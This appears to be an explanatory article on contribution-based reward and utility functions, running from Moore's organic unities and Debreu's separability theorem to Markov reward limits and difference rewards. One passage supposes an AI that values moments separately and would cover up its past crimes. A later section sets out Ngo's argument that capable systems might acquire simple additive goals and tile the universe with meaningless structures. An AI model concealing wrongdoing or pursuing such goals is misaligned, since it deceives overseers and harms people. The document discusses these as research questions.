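# Reward and utility functions that score parts by their contribution to a whole

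## Parts, wholes and three ways to score a part

A contribution-based reward function scores a part by how much it changes the value of the whole. Such functions matter in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trying actions and receiving numerical scores, because designers often care about the complete result but have to train or choose its parts separately. For example, a football coach picks and trains individual players to help the team win, and a language model writes a proof one line at a time, although the proof is valid or invalid as a whole. Economists and moral philosophers worked on this problem long before computer scientists did, and some of the ideas below come from them.

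### Basic terms

An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a robot or a language model. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses: for each situation, the policy gives an action or a probability for each possible action. A reward is a number that the training process assigns to what the agent did. The return is the total reward over a whole sequence of actions, usually with later rewards counting for less:

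R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1.

Training adjusts the policy so that the return it can expect goes up.

A world state is a complete description of the world at one moment. A utility function assigns a number to each world state, with higher numbers for better states. It represents what somebody wants, whereas a reward is a training signal. A reward is well designed if the trained policy produces states of high utility.

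The whole-level objective, G, is the function that rates the complete outcome, and it is all the designer ultimately cares about. G may be a utility function over world states or something narrower, such as a team's winning margin. Credit assignment means working out how much of a result each part is responsible for. If ten robots clear a warehouse in an hour, G is a single number, which alone does not show which robots helped and which got in the way.

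Group-relative training (GRPO), a common way of training language models, shows the difficulty on a small scale. It samples several answers to one prompt, scores each, and compares each score with the group's mean. If four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25, so the correct answer gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. (Many versions also divide by the spread of the scores.) Training makes the first answer more likely and the others less likely. In the basic form, every word of an answer receives the same number, so a pointless detour in a correct answer gets the same credit as the step that solved the problem.

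A designer can score a part in three ways:

- A local score depends on the part alone, without regard to the rest.
- A shared reward gives every part the full value of G.
- A contribution score measures how much the part changes G, given the rest. The simplest version, which researchers call a difference reward, is G with the part minus G without it.

The counterfactual baseline is the value G would have had without the part, or with some default in its place. Local scores are easy to compute and interpret, but they miss anything that depends on how parts combine. A shared reward is always aligned with G, but it is noisy because in a team of a hundred, the other ninety-nine members affect it far more than any one member does. A contribution score removes much of that noise, but it requires estimating G for a situation that never happened.

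### Two out of three: a car, a bike and the car keys

Suppose a person may keep two of three things: a car, a bike and the car's keys. The car is worth 5 with its keys and 0 without them. The bike is worth 3 whatever else the person has, and the keys alone are worth 0. Somebody who scores each item without thinking about combinations might give the car 5, the bike 3 and the keys 1.

| Pair | Sum of item prices | Real value (G) |
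|---|---|---|
| Car and bike | 8 | 3 |
| Car and keys | 6 | 5 |
| Bike and keys | 4 | 3 |

Choosing by the prices gives the person the car and the bike, but the car will not start without the keys, so this pair is actually worth 3. The best pair is the car and the keys, worth 5.

Better scores would fix this one choice. Scoring the keys at 4, for instance, would put the car and keys on top. But no fixed scores can also handle the case where the person may keep only one item. The best single item is the bike, so the bike would need a higher score than the keys. The best pair is the car and keys, and for that pair to beat the car and bike, the keys would need a higher score than the bike.

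A shared reward ranks the pairs correctly, since it is G, but it gives both items in a pair the same score. In the pair of car and bike, the useless car gets 3, the same as the bike. A contribution score correctly gives the car 0. Once the person has the car, the keys add 5 − 0 = 5 and the bike adds 3 − 0 = 3, so the keys are the right second choice.

Contribution scores have their own oddities. The keys contribute 5 beside the car and nothing beside the bike, so their contribution depends on what else is there. In the pair of car and keys, each item contributes 5, because losing either one destroys the whole value. Those two scores add up to 10, twice what the pair is worth, so they are not shares of G. Contribution scores also don't guarantee a good result for someone who picks one item at a time. At the start, the bike adds 3 while the car and the keys each add 0, but a person who takes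 the bike first and cannot give it back will never get above 3.

### Moore's organic unities

The best-known treatment in ethics of how the value of a whole relates to the values of its parts is G. E. Moore's *The Subject-Matter of Ethics* (1903), the opening chapter of *Principia Ethica*. Moore's principle of organic unities is that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. His example is the awareness of something beautiful, which he thought very valuable, even though a beautiful object that nobody perceives has little or no value. Moore argued that awareness does not add a large fixed amount of value wherever it occurs, because people are also aware of dull and neutral things, and those experiences may be worth almost nothing. Adding the value of awareness to the value of the object therefore cannot give the value of the whole.

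Heathwood (2013), in *Organic Unities*, collects other standard cases. An ugly patch of colour can make a painting more beautiful. Malicious pleasure is a difficult case for anyone who wants to add up the values of the parts. If one person's suffering is worth −10 and another person's pleasure in that suffering is worth +4, the sum is −6, so the pleasure appears to make the situation better. Most people would put the combination at −10 or lower.

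Alongside his principle, Moore held that a part has exactly the same value inside a whole as outside it, and that any difference between the whole's value and the sum of its parts' values belongs to the whole. To have value "merely as a part", he wrote, is "equivalent to having no value at all". He also distinguished parts from means. A valuable whole could not exist without its parts, whereas a means is necessary only because of how the world happens to work. The car keys are a means by this test, since a car that started at the touch of a finger would be just as good. The example therefore has the arithmetic of an organic unity but isn't one in Moore's sense. A utility function over world states does not distinguish parts from means, and scoring depends on the arithmetic.

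Other philosophers hold that the parts themselves can change value. Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argued that people had confused two distinctions, one between being good as an end and being good as a means, and the other between unconditional and conditional goodness. A thing can therefore be good as an end but only in the right circumstances. Dancy (2003), in *Are there organic unities?*, defended the further claim that even intrinsic value varies with context. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value*, Dancy holds that this variation can be large enough to turn a good thing bad. On this conditional reading, pleasure in another's pain is not good, so it doesn't contribute a +4 that something else has to outweigh.

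Brown (2007), in *Two kinds of holism about values*, traces the difference between the two readings to two assumptions: that the value of a whole is the sum of its parts' values, and that a part has the same value everywhere. Together they imply that value never depends on combination, which Brown considers absurd, so one of them must be rejected. Moore rejects the first and Dancy the second. Brown sides with Moore, partly because letting values change with context multiplies the number of values for no gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atomism/Holism about Value* also credits Brown with raising a related difficulty, which is that anyone who says a part's value changes must explain which part's value changed. When someone enjoys a pain, for example, they must explain why the pleasure becomes bad rather than the pain becoming worse. Moore doesn't have to choose, because he attributes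 the badness to the combination.

### Why the total comes out the same

Hurka (2003) argues in *Moore in the Middle* that Moore's reading and the conditional reading can always agree on the value of the whole. In his example, two states would each be worth 5 alone but are worth 15 together. On Moore's reading, the parts are still worth 5 each and the combination adds another 5. On the conditional reading, one part rises from 5 to 10 while the other stays at 5, so the total is also 15.

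Let v₁, …, vₙ be the values of the parts in isolation, and let h = G − (v₁ + … + vₙ) be the difference between the value of the whole and the sum of those values. Moore assigns h to the whole. On the conditional reading, h has to be divided among the parts, which is always possible, for example by assigning all of it to the first one.

Sometimes one description is still more natural than the other. Hurka prefers Moore's for deserved punishment, where the pain remains bad as pain even if it makes the situation as a whole better, which is why the fitting response to it is sombre. He prefers the conditional reading for a person who worked to preserve Venice and whose efforts succeed after their death, because the success seems to make that person's own life better. His third case is the view that whooping cranes have value but that no number of them could make up for the absence of humanity.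 If the first crane is worth 5, the second 2.5 and the third 1.25, the totals for one, two and three cranes are 5, 7.5 and 8.75. To get the same totals with every crane worth 5, one has to subtract 2.5 from the pair and 6.25 from the trio, and the penalty has to keep growing at exactly the right rate. Hurka calls this kind of construction hopelessly artificial.

Under either reading, a reward designer still has to define G by deciding what each combination of parts is worth. The number of combinations grows quickly, from 8 with three optional parts to more than a million with twenty. A designer who assigns values to the parts but leaves their interactions for later has not yet specified the objective.

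The second consequence is that G alone cannot settle which division of credit among the parts is right. Hurka's result covers totals, but training often uses the scores of individual parts, and h can be divided among them in infinitely many ways. In the case of the car and keys, h is 5, and the conditional reading could assign 5 and 0, 0 and 5, or 2.5 each, all with the same G. Contribution scores avoid the question because they do not have to add up to G. Shares that do add up to G require a further principle of fairness or symmetry.

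### The case for summing and the case against

Adding up the parts still has the advantage of simplicity. Heathwood describes summation as the simplest answer to how a life's value relates to the value of its days. It is also practical for a designer, because a sum over twenty parts needs twenty numbers instead of a million, and each part can be scored without looking at the others.

Even a sum depends on what counts as a part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a whole made of three independent goods worth 10, 20 and 30. The total should be 60. But the three possible pairs, worth 30, 40 and 50, are also parts of the whole, and adding them too brings the total to 180. Defenders of summing therefore pick out a set of basic values and add up only those.

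They can also use that choice to answer the counterexamples. Heathwood explains that one can deny that bare pleasure has any value, and assign value only to fuller states such as being pleased by a particular fact. The malicious case then contains no good part to add. Against other counterexamples, such as the claim that a varied life is better than a monotonous one, critics reply that monotony is bad because it causes boredom, which the sum already counts. These replies are reasonable, but the first succeeds by making the parts bigger, and if carried far enough it leaves the whole as the only part.

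Chappell (2011), in *Value Holism*, argues at length against summing. He uses "value holism" for the view that what a part adds depends on what other parts there are. One of his arguments is about length of life. A twenty-five-year-old can either die at 75 for certain or take an even chance of living to 125 or dying at once. Both options offer fifty more years on average, so a sum over equally good years rates them the same. Chappell thinks the certain fifty years are better because a second fifty would add less than the first, not merely because people dislike risk. The value per year can also rise with more years. Twenty more years may be worth more than twenty times as much as one more year to someone who wants to raise a family.

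A defender of summing might replace the plain sum with a sum of square roots, for example, which changes how much it matters to spread value over many moments. Chappell replies that no formula of this type solves the real problem, which is that how much a good such as having a child matters may depend on whether the person already has a similar good.

Another of Chappell's arguments draws on an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues. Subjects held a hand in very cold water for sixty seconds, and on another occasion did the same for sixty seconds plus thirty more while the water warmed slightly but stayed unpleasant. Most chose to repeat the longer trial. Kahneman's group considered this a mistake, since more pain had made the episode seem better. Chappell would rather accept the subjects' judgment, but he concedes that the arguments about whether they misremembered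 end in a stalemate, so the experiment doesn't strongly support either side.

His argument from diversity is harder to answer. Chappell proposes that things count for less the less distinct they are from one another. Suppose a gallery with one fine painting can acquire either an exact copy of it or a different painting that would be equally good on its own. Any sum of separate scores, with or without square roots, rates the two purchases equally, because the two paintings have equal scores. If the different painting is the better purchase, then G is not a sum over paintings. Adjusting the individual scores won't help, because the difference lies in how the paintings relate to each other.

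If duplicates count for less, the same principle implies that many identical experiences of suffering are less bad than they seem. Torturing a billion people might then be no worse than torturing one, which sounds absurd. Chappell replies that real people differ in their memories and thoughts, so the discount would hardly apply to them, and that intuitions about perfect copies are unclear. This reply is weaker than the argument it is meant to defend, but it does suggest that a designer who discounts duplicates should do so where variety is the goal and be slow to extend the discount to harms.

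Both camps have trouble with populations. Hurka (2014), in *Value Theory*, points out that if the value of a population is the sum of the value in its members' lives, a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller one of people who flourish. Averaging avoids this result and makes each life's contribution depend on the others. Adding a life worth 5 to nine lives worth 10 each lowers the average from 10 to 9.5, while adding it to nine lives worth 2 each raises the average from 2 to 2.3. Hurka objects that, under averaging, adding a happy person can make a population worse merely because others are happier. Chappell also rejects simple averaging, and he admits that holism leaves so many options open that it may look like fitting a curve to one's intuitions. Summing is simpler and is the better choice wherever the parts do not interact, but the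 designer has to check whether that is true of G.

The question comes up for six kinds of part in AI systems. Features of an outcome, like the car and its keys, may have value only together. Agents in a team share a result that none of them produced alone. Steps in time lead to an outcome whose value may be unknown until the last step. Members of a set, such as several answers to one prompt, may repeat each other. Criteria such as accuracy and clarity have to combine into one judgement of quality. Effects on the world include damage that a score for the assigned task leaves out.

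## When the value of a whole is a sum over its parts

The simplest whole-level objective is a sum in which each part has its own term. Economists call such a function additively separable. For a whole with parts x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, this means that

G(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ),

where each uᵢ depends on one part only. If G has this form, a designer can score every part in isolation and lose nothing. Replacing a default d in position i with xᵢ changes G by uᵢ(xᵢ) − uᵢ(d), whatever the other parts are, so the contribution score is just the local score minus a constant.

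The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates the sum with a person choosing a flat by its size, location and rent. If 40 square metres is worth 1, a central location is worth 2 and a rent of £500 is worth −1, a flat with all three is worth 2. These numbers already include how much the person cares about each attribute. *Factored Utility*, a section of a textbook on artificial intelligence, gives each feature a score from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) and a separate weight for how much it matters, with the weights adding up to 1. A feature's weight is found by measuring how much the utility changes when that feature goes from its worst value to its best and the others stay fixed. This works only if the change is the same whatever values the other features have.

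Even when a sum is appropriate, it can rank options wrongly if the list of parts counts the same thing more than once. Suppose flat A is small, central and expensive, and flat B is larger, cheaper and in the suburbs. Someone who scores location, size and cost might get 2 − 1 − 3 = −2 for A and −2 + 3 − 1 = 0 for B. If they then add "short commute" and "can get up later" to the list, worth 1 each to A and −1 each to B, A rises to 0 and B falls to −2. The ranking flips because the new entries count location two more times.

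### When a ranking has an additive form

Before choosing any numbers, a designer can use preferences to check whether a sum is possible. Preferences are weakly separable if the better of two values for one part never depends on the other parts. Most people's preference for lower rent passes this test, because they prefer it whatever the size and location of the flat. A preference for equality fails. Someone who wants four friends to be equally happy ranks happiness levels of (2, 2, 2, 2) above (2, 2, 2, 8), but (8, 8, 8, 8) above (8, 8, 8, 2), so whether they prefer 2 or 8 for the fourth friend depends on the other three.

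A sum requires more than weak separability. Suppose a person prefers a flat of 50 square metres in the centre to one of 40 square metres at the beach when both rent for £500, but prefers the beach flat when both rent for £400. The person's ranking of size and location together depends on the rent, even if they always prefer more space, other things being equal. Preferences are strongly separable if the ranking of values for any subset of the parts never depends on the remaining parts.

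In 1960, the economist Gérard Debreu proved that, under some technical conditions, if preferences are complete and transitive and at least three parts matter, they have an additive form if and only if they are strongly separable. An additive form implies strong separability because when two wholes agree on some of their parts, the terms for those parts cancel in the comparison, so their values cannot affect which whole has the higher sum. The converse is harder to prove.

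The example of the car, the bike and the keys violates Debreu's condition, because the bike is better than the keys for a person without the car but worse for a person who has it.

With only two parts, strong separability is no stronger than weak separability, and neither is enough to make the value of the whole a sum. The extra condition needed is double cancellation. If (a₁, b₁) is at least as good as (a₂, b₂), and (a₂, b₃) is at least as good as (a₃, b₁), then (a₁, b₃) must be at least as good as (a₃, b₂). A sum meets this condition because, when the inequalities for the first two comparisons are added, the terms for a₂ and b₁ appear on both sides and cancel.

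Checking every subset for separability would be tedious when there are many parts. The economist W. M. Gorman showed in 1968 that if two overlapping groups of parts are each separable from the rest, so are their union and their overlap, provided every part matters. With twenty parts, one therefore needs to check only the nineteen neighbouring pairs (parts 1 and 2, parts 2 and 3, and so on).

A part's measured value can also depend on whether the designer measures it alone or within the whole. In *Separability*, Weirich (2015) describes a diner who prefers less pepper to more when tasting it by itself, but prefers two dashes to one in both a carrot salad and a beet salad. The preference for two dashes doesn't depend on which salad it is, but it is the opposite of the preference for pepper alone. Weirich therefore defines separability as agreement between the ranking of the part and the ranking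 of the whole. A designer who measured pepper in isolation would consistently score one dash above two, which is the wrong order for both salads.

### Gambles, complements and substitutes

Debreu's theorem concerns the ranking of finished outcomes, and a sum can reproduce a ranking even when G itself is not a sum. For example, if the value of a rectangular field is its area, G is the product of the two side lengths, but adding the logarithms of those lengths ranks fields in the same order.

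The two functions can rank options differently when outcomes are uncertain, which matters because reinforcement learning maximises an expected value. A fair coin flip between a 10-by-10 field and a 1-by-1 field gives an average area of (100 + 1)/2 = 50.5. A flip between a 10-by-1 field and a 1-by-10 field gives 10. The sum of the base-10 logarithms of length and width averages 1 for both flips, so an agent trained on that sum would be indifferent between them.

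The decision theorist Peter Fishburn identified the condition for gambles, called additive independence, in the 1960s. Preferences satisfy it if any two gambles that give each part, taken by itself, the same odds are equally good. Preferences over the car and its keys also violate this condition. A coin flip between "car and keys" and "nothing" gives a half chance of the car and a half chance of the keys, and so does a flip between "car only" and "keys only". The first flip is worth (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5 and the second is worth (0 + 0)/2 = 0. Any separate scores for the car and the keys would give the two flips the same expected total.

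The size of the gap depends on how strongly the parts interact. For two yes-or-no parts, let

I = G(both) − G(first only) − G(second only) + G(neither).

The flip between both and neither is worth I/2 more than the flip between one and the other. For the car and keys, I is 5, which gives the gap of 2.5. The parts are complements if I is positive, because each adds more when the other is present, and substitutes if I is negative, because each then adds less. In *Factored Utility*, a plane booking and a hotel booking for the same day are complements, while two outings on one day are substitutes for a traveller who would enjoy only one of them. But the outings may be complements if they are near each other but a long journey away, because only the pair makes the journey worthwhile. G is additive only if I is zero for every pair, in all circumstances the designer cares about.

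### Sums over overlapping groups

When a few parts interact, the designer does not have to give up on sums altogether. Under generalised additive independence, G is a sum of terms that each cover a small group of parts, and the groups may overlap. If each variable is 1 when the person has the item and 0 otherwise, the earlier example becomes

G = 5·car·keys + 3·bike.

If storing a car and a bike together lowers the total value by 1, the designer can subtract another term, 1·car·bike, which puts the car in two groups. The expected value of such a sum depends on the probability of each combination within a group, but not on any correlation between parts that share no group, such as the keys and the bike.

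The saving can be very large. For 20 yes-or-no parts, the number of values that a designer has to specify is as follows:

| Form of G | Values to specify |
|---|---|
| One term for each part | 20 |
| Those terms and one for each of the 190 pairs | 210 |
| Those terms and one for each of the 1,140 triples | 1,350 |
| A separate value for every complete outcome | 1,048,576 |

Terms for single parts and pairs cannot represent every value function. Suppose a safe needs three keys, and its contents are worth 1. Any one key is worth 0, so the term for each key must be 0. Any two keys are worth 0, so the term for each pair must be 0. The sum for all three keys is then 0, when it should be 1. The designer needs a term for the three keys together, and a safe that needs twenty keys would need a term for all twenty.

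The values are also harder to find by asking people. With the storage cost included, the question "How much does the car add?" has four answers: 0 alone, 5 with the keys, −1 with the bike, and 4 with both. The designer therefore has to ask about combinations and know in advance which ones matter.

### One reward for each step

Designers rely on additive separability most heavily when the parts are moments in time. In reinforcement learning, the return adds up the rewards from each step, so a designer who uses it treats the value of an episode as a sum over its steps.

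The conditions for this look reasonable in simple cases. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* considers a person who cares only about how much pleasure they have each day. If their ranking of what happens on some days never depends on what happens on the others, Debreu's theorem gives a sum over days. Discounting follows from one more condition, called stationarity, which is that a better sequence of days remains better if the same extra day comes before both sequences. The value of the sequence p₁, p₂, p₃, … is then

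u(p₁) + δ·u(p₂) + δ²·u(p₃) + …,

which is the discounted return, with δ in the role of γ.

People disagree about whether value in general works like this. Katja Grace's *Normative reductionism* (2019) is named after the view that the value of a world history equals the value of its parts. On this view, someone can compare two histories that differ only between two dates without knowing what happened at any other time. One commenter objected that a book's enjoyability is not the sum of its pages' enjoyability, and that some of their own values concern relationships between people. Another objected that the view leaves out the wish to have true beliefs about the past. An AI system that valued each moment separately might cover up its past crimes, because once all the evidence was gone, no later moment would be any worse.

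A third commenter replied that if nobody can ever detect a difference, it cannot affect anyone's utility. That is true if utility means satisfaction. But a utility function over world states can assign a lower value to a world where people are deceived, even if they never find out, and many people would choose such a function.

### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which is that all goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) worked out which preferences it holds for.

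The starting point is the four axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the standard account of rational choice between gambles. Here the outcomes are histories, meaning complete sequences of observations and actions.

- Completeness: for any two gambles, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
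- Independence: mixing the same third gamble into A and B, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences that satisfy these axioms have a utility function u over histories, and the preferred gamble is always the one with the higher expected u. The reward for a step t after a history h can already be defined as the change in utility that the step causes, u(h followed by t) − u(h), and these rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. But calculating such a reward may require remembering the entire history.

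Standard reinforcement learning uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. To obtain one, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, Temporal γ-Indifference. Suppose the same step t comes before two different histories, A and B. The axiom requires the difference in value between them to shrink by a factor γ(t), which may depend on the step but not on the histories:

u(t then A) − u(t then B) = γ(t)·[u(A) − u(B)].

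If A is worth 10, B is worth 4 and γ(t) is 0.5, the gap between them has to shrink from 6 to 3. The original axiom states this requirement in terms of indifference between gambles rather than utilities. When γ(t) is 1, it means that someone with an equal chance of living through A or B must not mind which of the two has the extra step in front of it.

Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a reward r for each step such that

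u(t then h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h).

Applying this equation repeatedly turns the utility of a history into a discounted sum of rewards. They also showed that if γ(t) may be any non-negative number, then, given the other four axioms, the fifth is equivalent to a simpler condition: A is at least as good as B if and only if "t then A" is at least as good as "t then B". This means that what has happened so far must not change which future is better.

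This result means that whether the reward hypothesis holds depends on what a person wants. The first four axioms are widely accepted as requirements of rationality, although each has its critics. The fifth is much harder to defend as one, because it is not irrational to want a second dessert less than the first, or to want to finish a job one has started.

### Tasks that a reward on the current state cannot express

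Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had already found a very small task that breaks the rule. It has two states and two actions, and the designer wants the agent to take a different action in each state. In a simplified version, an agent passes through a left room and then a right room, pressing a red or a blue button in each. Red then blue and blue then red are both acceptable, but pressing the same colour twice is not.

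Let the rewards be L(red) and L(blue) in the left room, and R(red) and R(blue) in the right. The two acceptable sequences have returns of L(red) + R(blue) and L(blue) + R(red). The two unacceptable ones have L(red) + R(red) and L(blue) + R(blue). Each pair of returns adds up to the same total, so the acceptable sequences cannot both have higher returns than the unacceptable ones. The task has the same structure as Fishburn's coin flip, with moments in place of possessions. It also violates the fifth axiom, because the better choice in the second room depends on the choice made in the first.

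The same problem arises for a robot on a grid whose task is to pick any direction and keep moving in it. Going north from one square is right only if the robot also goes north from all the others, and a reward that depends only on position and action cannot express that condition.

Another example from Abel and colleagues is less convincing. The designer requires a particular action in a state that the agent never reaches. No reward can favour a policy for what it would do there, but as Bowling and colleagues point out, policies that differ only in that state produce identical histories. Someone who cares only about what happens has no reason to prefer one of them.

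Such failures also occur in randomly generated tasks. Abel and colleagues repeatedly drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and checked whether some Markov reward made exactly the policies in each set optimal. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no such reward, and the share of sets that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also found an efficient algorithm that constructs a suitable reward or shows that none exists, but it requires a full description of the environment. They proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

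In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) studied three classes of task that designers want and concluded that a Markov reward can express almost none of the tasks in them.

Multi-objective tasks have several rewards that the designer has to combine. Skalse and Abate proved that a single Markov reward can reproduce the designer's ranking of policies only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of the original rewards. Suppose a robot makes ten deliveries to two hospital wards, and the designer judges it by the number of deliveries to the ward that receives fewer. Always serving the first ward gives (10, 0), always serving the second gives (0, 10), and alternating gives (5, 5). The designer prefers alternating, but any weighted sum scores it halfway between the other two policies, so it cannot rank above both. Similar problems arise for strict priorities, for counting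 how many targets a policy meets, and for maximising one reward once another has reached a minimum.

In a risk-sensitive task, the designer would accept a lower average return for more certainty. For example, a designer might prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists often represent this preference with a curved function such as the square root, which gives the certain option a score of about 2.24 and the gamble an expected score of about 1.66. The expected value is still a sum over possible outcomes, but it is no longer a sum over steps, because the square root applies to the total. Skalse and Abate proved that, if γ is at least 0.5, a new Markov reward that ranks all conceivable trajectories in the same order as the old one can only rescale the return and add a constant, so the new return cannot be a curved function of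 the old one.

In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1. If the objective is the mean minus three times the variance, the first policy scores 0.75 and the second scores 1. The second policy depends on the first reward, so if the current state does not record that reward, no Markov reward can make this policy the only optimal one.

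Modal tasks concern what an agent could do rather than what it does. One example is "always be able to return to the start", which an agent can satisfy without ever returning. In a known environment, the designer can penalise every state from which the agent cannot return. But these states differ from one environment to another. Skalse and Abate proved that no single ordinary reward expresses a modal task in all environments, unless the task does not really depend on the environment.

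"Almost none" depends on the strict standard that the reward must rank all policies as the designer would. If the designer only wants one policy to be optimal, and that policy always takes the same action in the same state, a suitable Markov reward always exists. A reward of 1 for each action the policy would take and 0 for every other action is enough. Skalse and Abate prefer the strict standard, with good reason, because training in complex environments rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly. This simple reward also assumes that the designer already knows what the agent should do in every state.

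### Memory, whole trajectories and other remedies

The usual remedy is to add memory to the state. A robot that remembers which button it pressed in the first room can be rewarded for pressing the other one in the second. A reward function can then express the task, because "in the second room after pressing red" and "in the second room after pressing blue" are different states with different rewards.

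A reward machine is a compact way to track progress through a task and set the reward accordingly. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has to complete three office jobs in a fixed order, with rewards of 1, 2 and 10. The reward for reaching the third location has to depend on whether the first two jobs are complete. Four states, one for each number of completed jobs from zero to three, are enough to record that.

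The number of memory states an agent needs depends on how much of the past affects the reward. Twenty jobs in a fixed order need 21 states. If the agent can do the jobs in any order and the reward depends on exactly which ones it has finished, it needs 1,048,576, the same as the number of complete outcomes for twenty yes-or-no parts. The agent may also have to learn how to act in each combination of memory state and location. In the extreme case, the reward depends on the entire history. Abel and colleagues doubt that such rewards are a reasonable target for learning, because the number of possible histories grows so quickly with their length.

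*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) proves that when the state identifies the whole text so far, any score for a finished answer can be written as a sum of scores for its steps. Language models already meet this condition, since the natural state for a model writing an answer is the prompt plus all the text so far. Each step receives the score of the text through that step minus the score of the text before it. If the running scores are 0, 2, −1 and 4, the steps receive 2, −3 and 5, which add up to the final 4.

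The proof guarantees that the sum exists, but not that the step scores are informative. The total would still be 4 if the two intermediate scores were 100 and −50. Useful step scores require a meaningful way to value unfinished work, a problem that process rewards and reward shaping address. Long texts also rarely repeat exactly, so a model has to generalise from similar texts rather than learn about each one separately.

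The other main remedy is to score whole trajectories instead of steps. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) uses a human evaluation that assigns a number to each complete trajectory, and this number need not split into step scores. Such an evaluation can express the two-button task and a preference for a good ending. But all the steps in a long trajectory then share one reward, so the original problem of credit assignment returns, as it does in basic group-relative training.

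Some goals need more than one number, however much memory there is. For example, a designer might refuse any increase in the chance of a fatal accident, however small, for any improvement in punctuality. This preference violates continuity, since no mixture of outcomes balances the two. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) build on an older result that preferences without continuity correspond to lists of utilities in order of priority, where the second matters only if the first is tied. They identify a practical condition under which two numbers are necessary, and show that optimal policies under such lists keep many of the convenient properties of ordinary optimal policies.

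Goals that limit an average, such as "maximise speed, but keep the expected safety score at or above zero", can violate independence. Suppose plan A has speed 5 and safety 0, and plan B has speed 10 and safety −1. The designer must choose A, because B breaks the safety limit. If each plan is mixed half and half with a third plan that has speed 0 and safety 1, the mixture with A has speed 2.5 and safety 0.5, and the mixture with B has speed 5 and safety 0. Both mixtures meet the limit, so the designer now prefers the one with B. Bowling and colleagues use a similar reversal to show the violation.

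*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares these approaches as languages for describing goals. It lists several as more expressive than Markov reward: average reward, risk-sensitive objectives, constraints, strict priorities, temporal logic (formulas about the order of events) and programs that produce rewards. A major practical advantage of Markov reward is that an algorithm can calculate the value of a state from the values of the states that follow it, and much of reinforcement learning depends on this. The popularity of per-step rewards is therefore better evidence that they are convenient than that they accurately describe what people want.

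### Would capable systems come to prefer sums?

In the cases so far, the designer chose the form of the objective. Richard Ngo, an AI alignment researcher, has laid out an argument that an AI system might also develop additive goals, whatever its designers intended. He presents it as his reconstruction of ideas from Eliezer Yudkowsky, another alignment researcher, and does not claim to endorse it.

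Ngo begins with the idea that intelligence involves compression. For example, a scientist who knows a law does not need to store every observation. He argues that as systems become more intelligent, there will be strong pressure for all their internal representations, including those of their goals, to become simpler. In his view, the simplest goals are linearly decomposable, meaning that a system can evaluate them by adding up separate evaluations of many small components, such as regions of space, moments, possible outcomes or features. Simple goals are also broad in scope, because a limit such as "only in this room" takes extra information to describe.

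Together these claims suggest that if G is a sum of the same function u over n small regions of space, and the system can arrange each region freely, the best plan is to find the pattern with the highest u and repeat it n times. Concepts such as freedom and justice do not apply to a region a few atoms wide, so they could not be part of such a goal. The system would fill the universe with copies of some tiny structure that means nothing to people. Ngo sees a partial human parallel in hedonic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure and suffering matter, which appears to favour filling the universe with whatever produces the most pleasure per unit of matter.

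Several readers rejected the step from simpler representations to simpler goals. They argued that a better theory of the world lets a system describe the same goal in new terms, and that a good compression preserves what it compresses. Ngo replied that there may be no clean boundary between goals and beliefs, so pressure to simplify one would probably affect the other. Another reader pointed out that more intelligent animals represent each thing more efficiently but also represent more things. A dog's goals seem more complex than a single-celled organism's, and a person's more complex still. This objection is strong because Ngo's conclusion requires goals to become simpler overall, which may not happen if a system compresses each goal but also acquires new ones.

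Another problem is that simple goals are not always additive. One score for each part is certainly simpler than one value for each combination, which supports Ngo. But "all twenty parts must be present" takes only a few words to describe, and it is far from additive, since no part is worth anything without the other nineteen. One reader made a related point about image-recognition networks, whose later layers can represent "there is a dog" compactly even though the concept applies to a large area of the picture. A system with such concepts could have a short description of a goal about large structures, so pressure toward simplicity might lead it to a goal in which the parts matter only in combination.

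## Difference rewards: the whole with the part minus the whole without it

When G is not a sum, a designer cannot score an agent in isolation. In the late 1990s, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, both at NASA's Ames Research Center, developed a theory of how to score agents in this case. They were thinking of systems such as satellite constellations, teams of planetary rovers and networks of data routers, in which each machine learns from its own reward with little or no central control.

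Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, describe designing a team as an inverse problem, in which the designer starts from the desired overall result and has to find individual rewards that will bring it about. Economists usually work in the other direction, predicting what the whole economy will do from how individuals behave. Wolpert and Tumer look for rewards with two properties, factoredness and learnability.

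### Factored rewards

An agent's reward is factored if, whenever the agent changes its own behaviour and everyone else's stays the same, its reward goes up exactly when G goes up. Let z be the complete list of what all the agents do, and let z₋ᵢ be that list without agent i. The reward gᵢ is factored if, for any z and z′ that differ only in what agent i does,

gᵢ(z′) > gᵢ(z) if and only if G(z′) > G(z).

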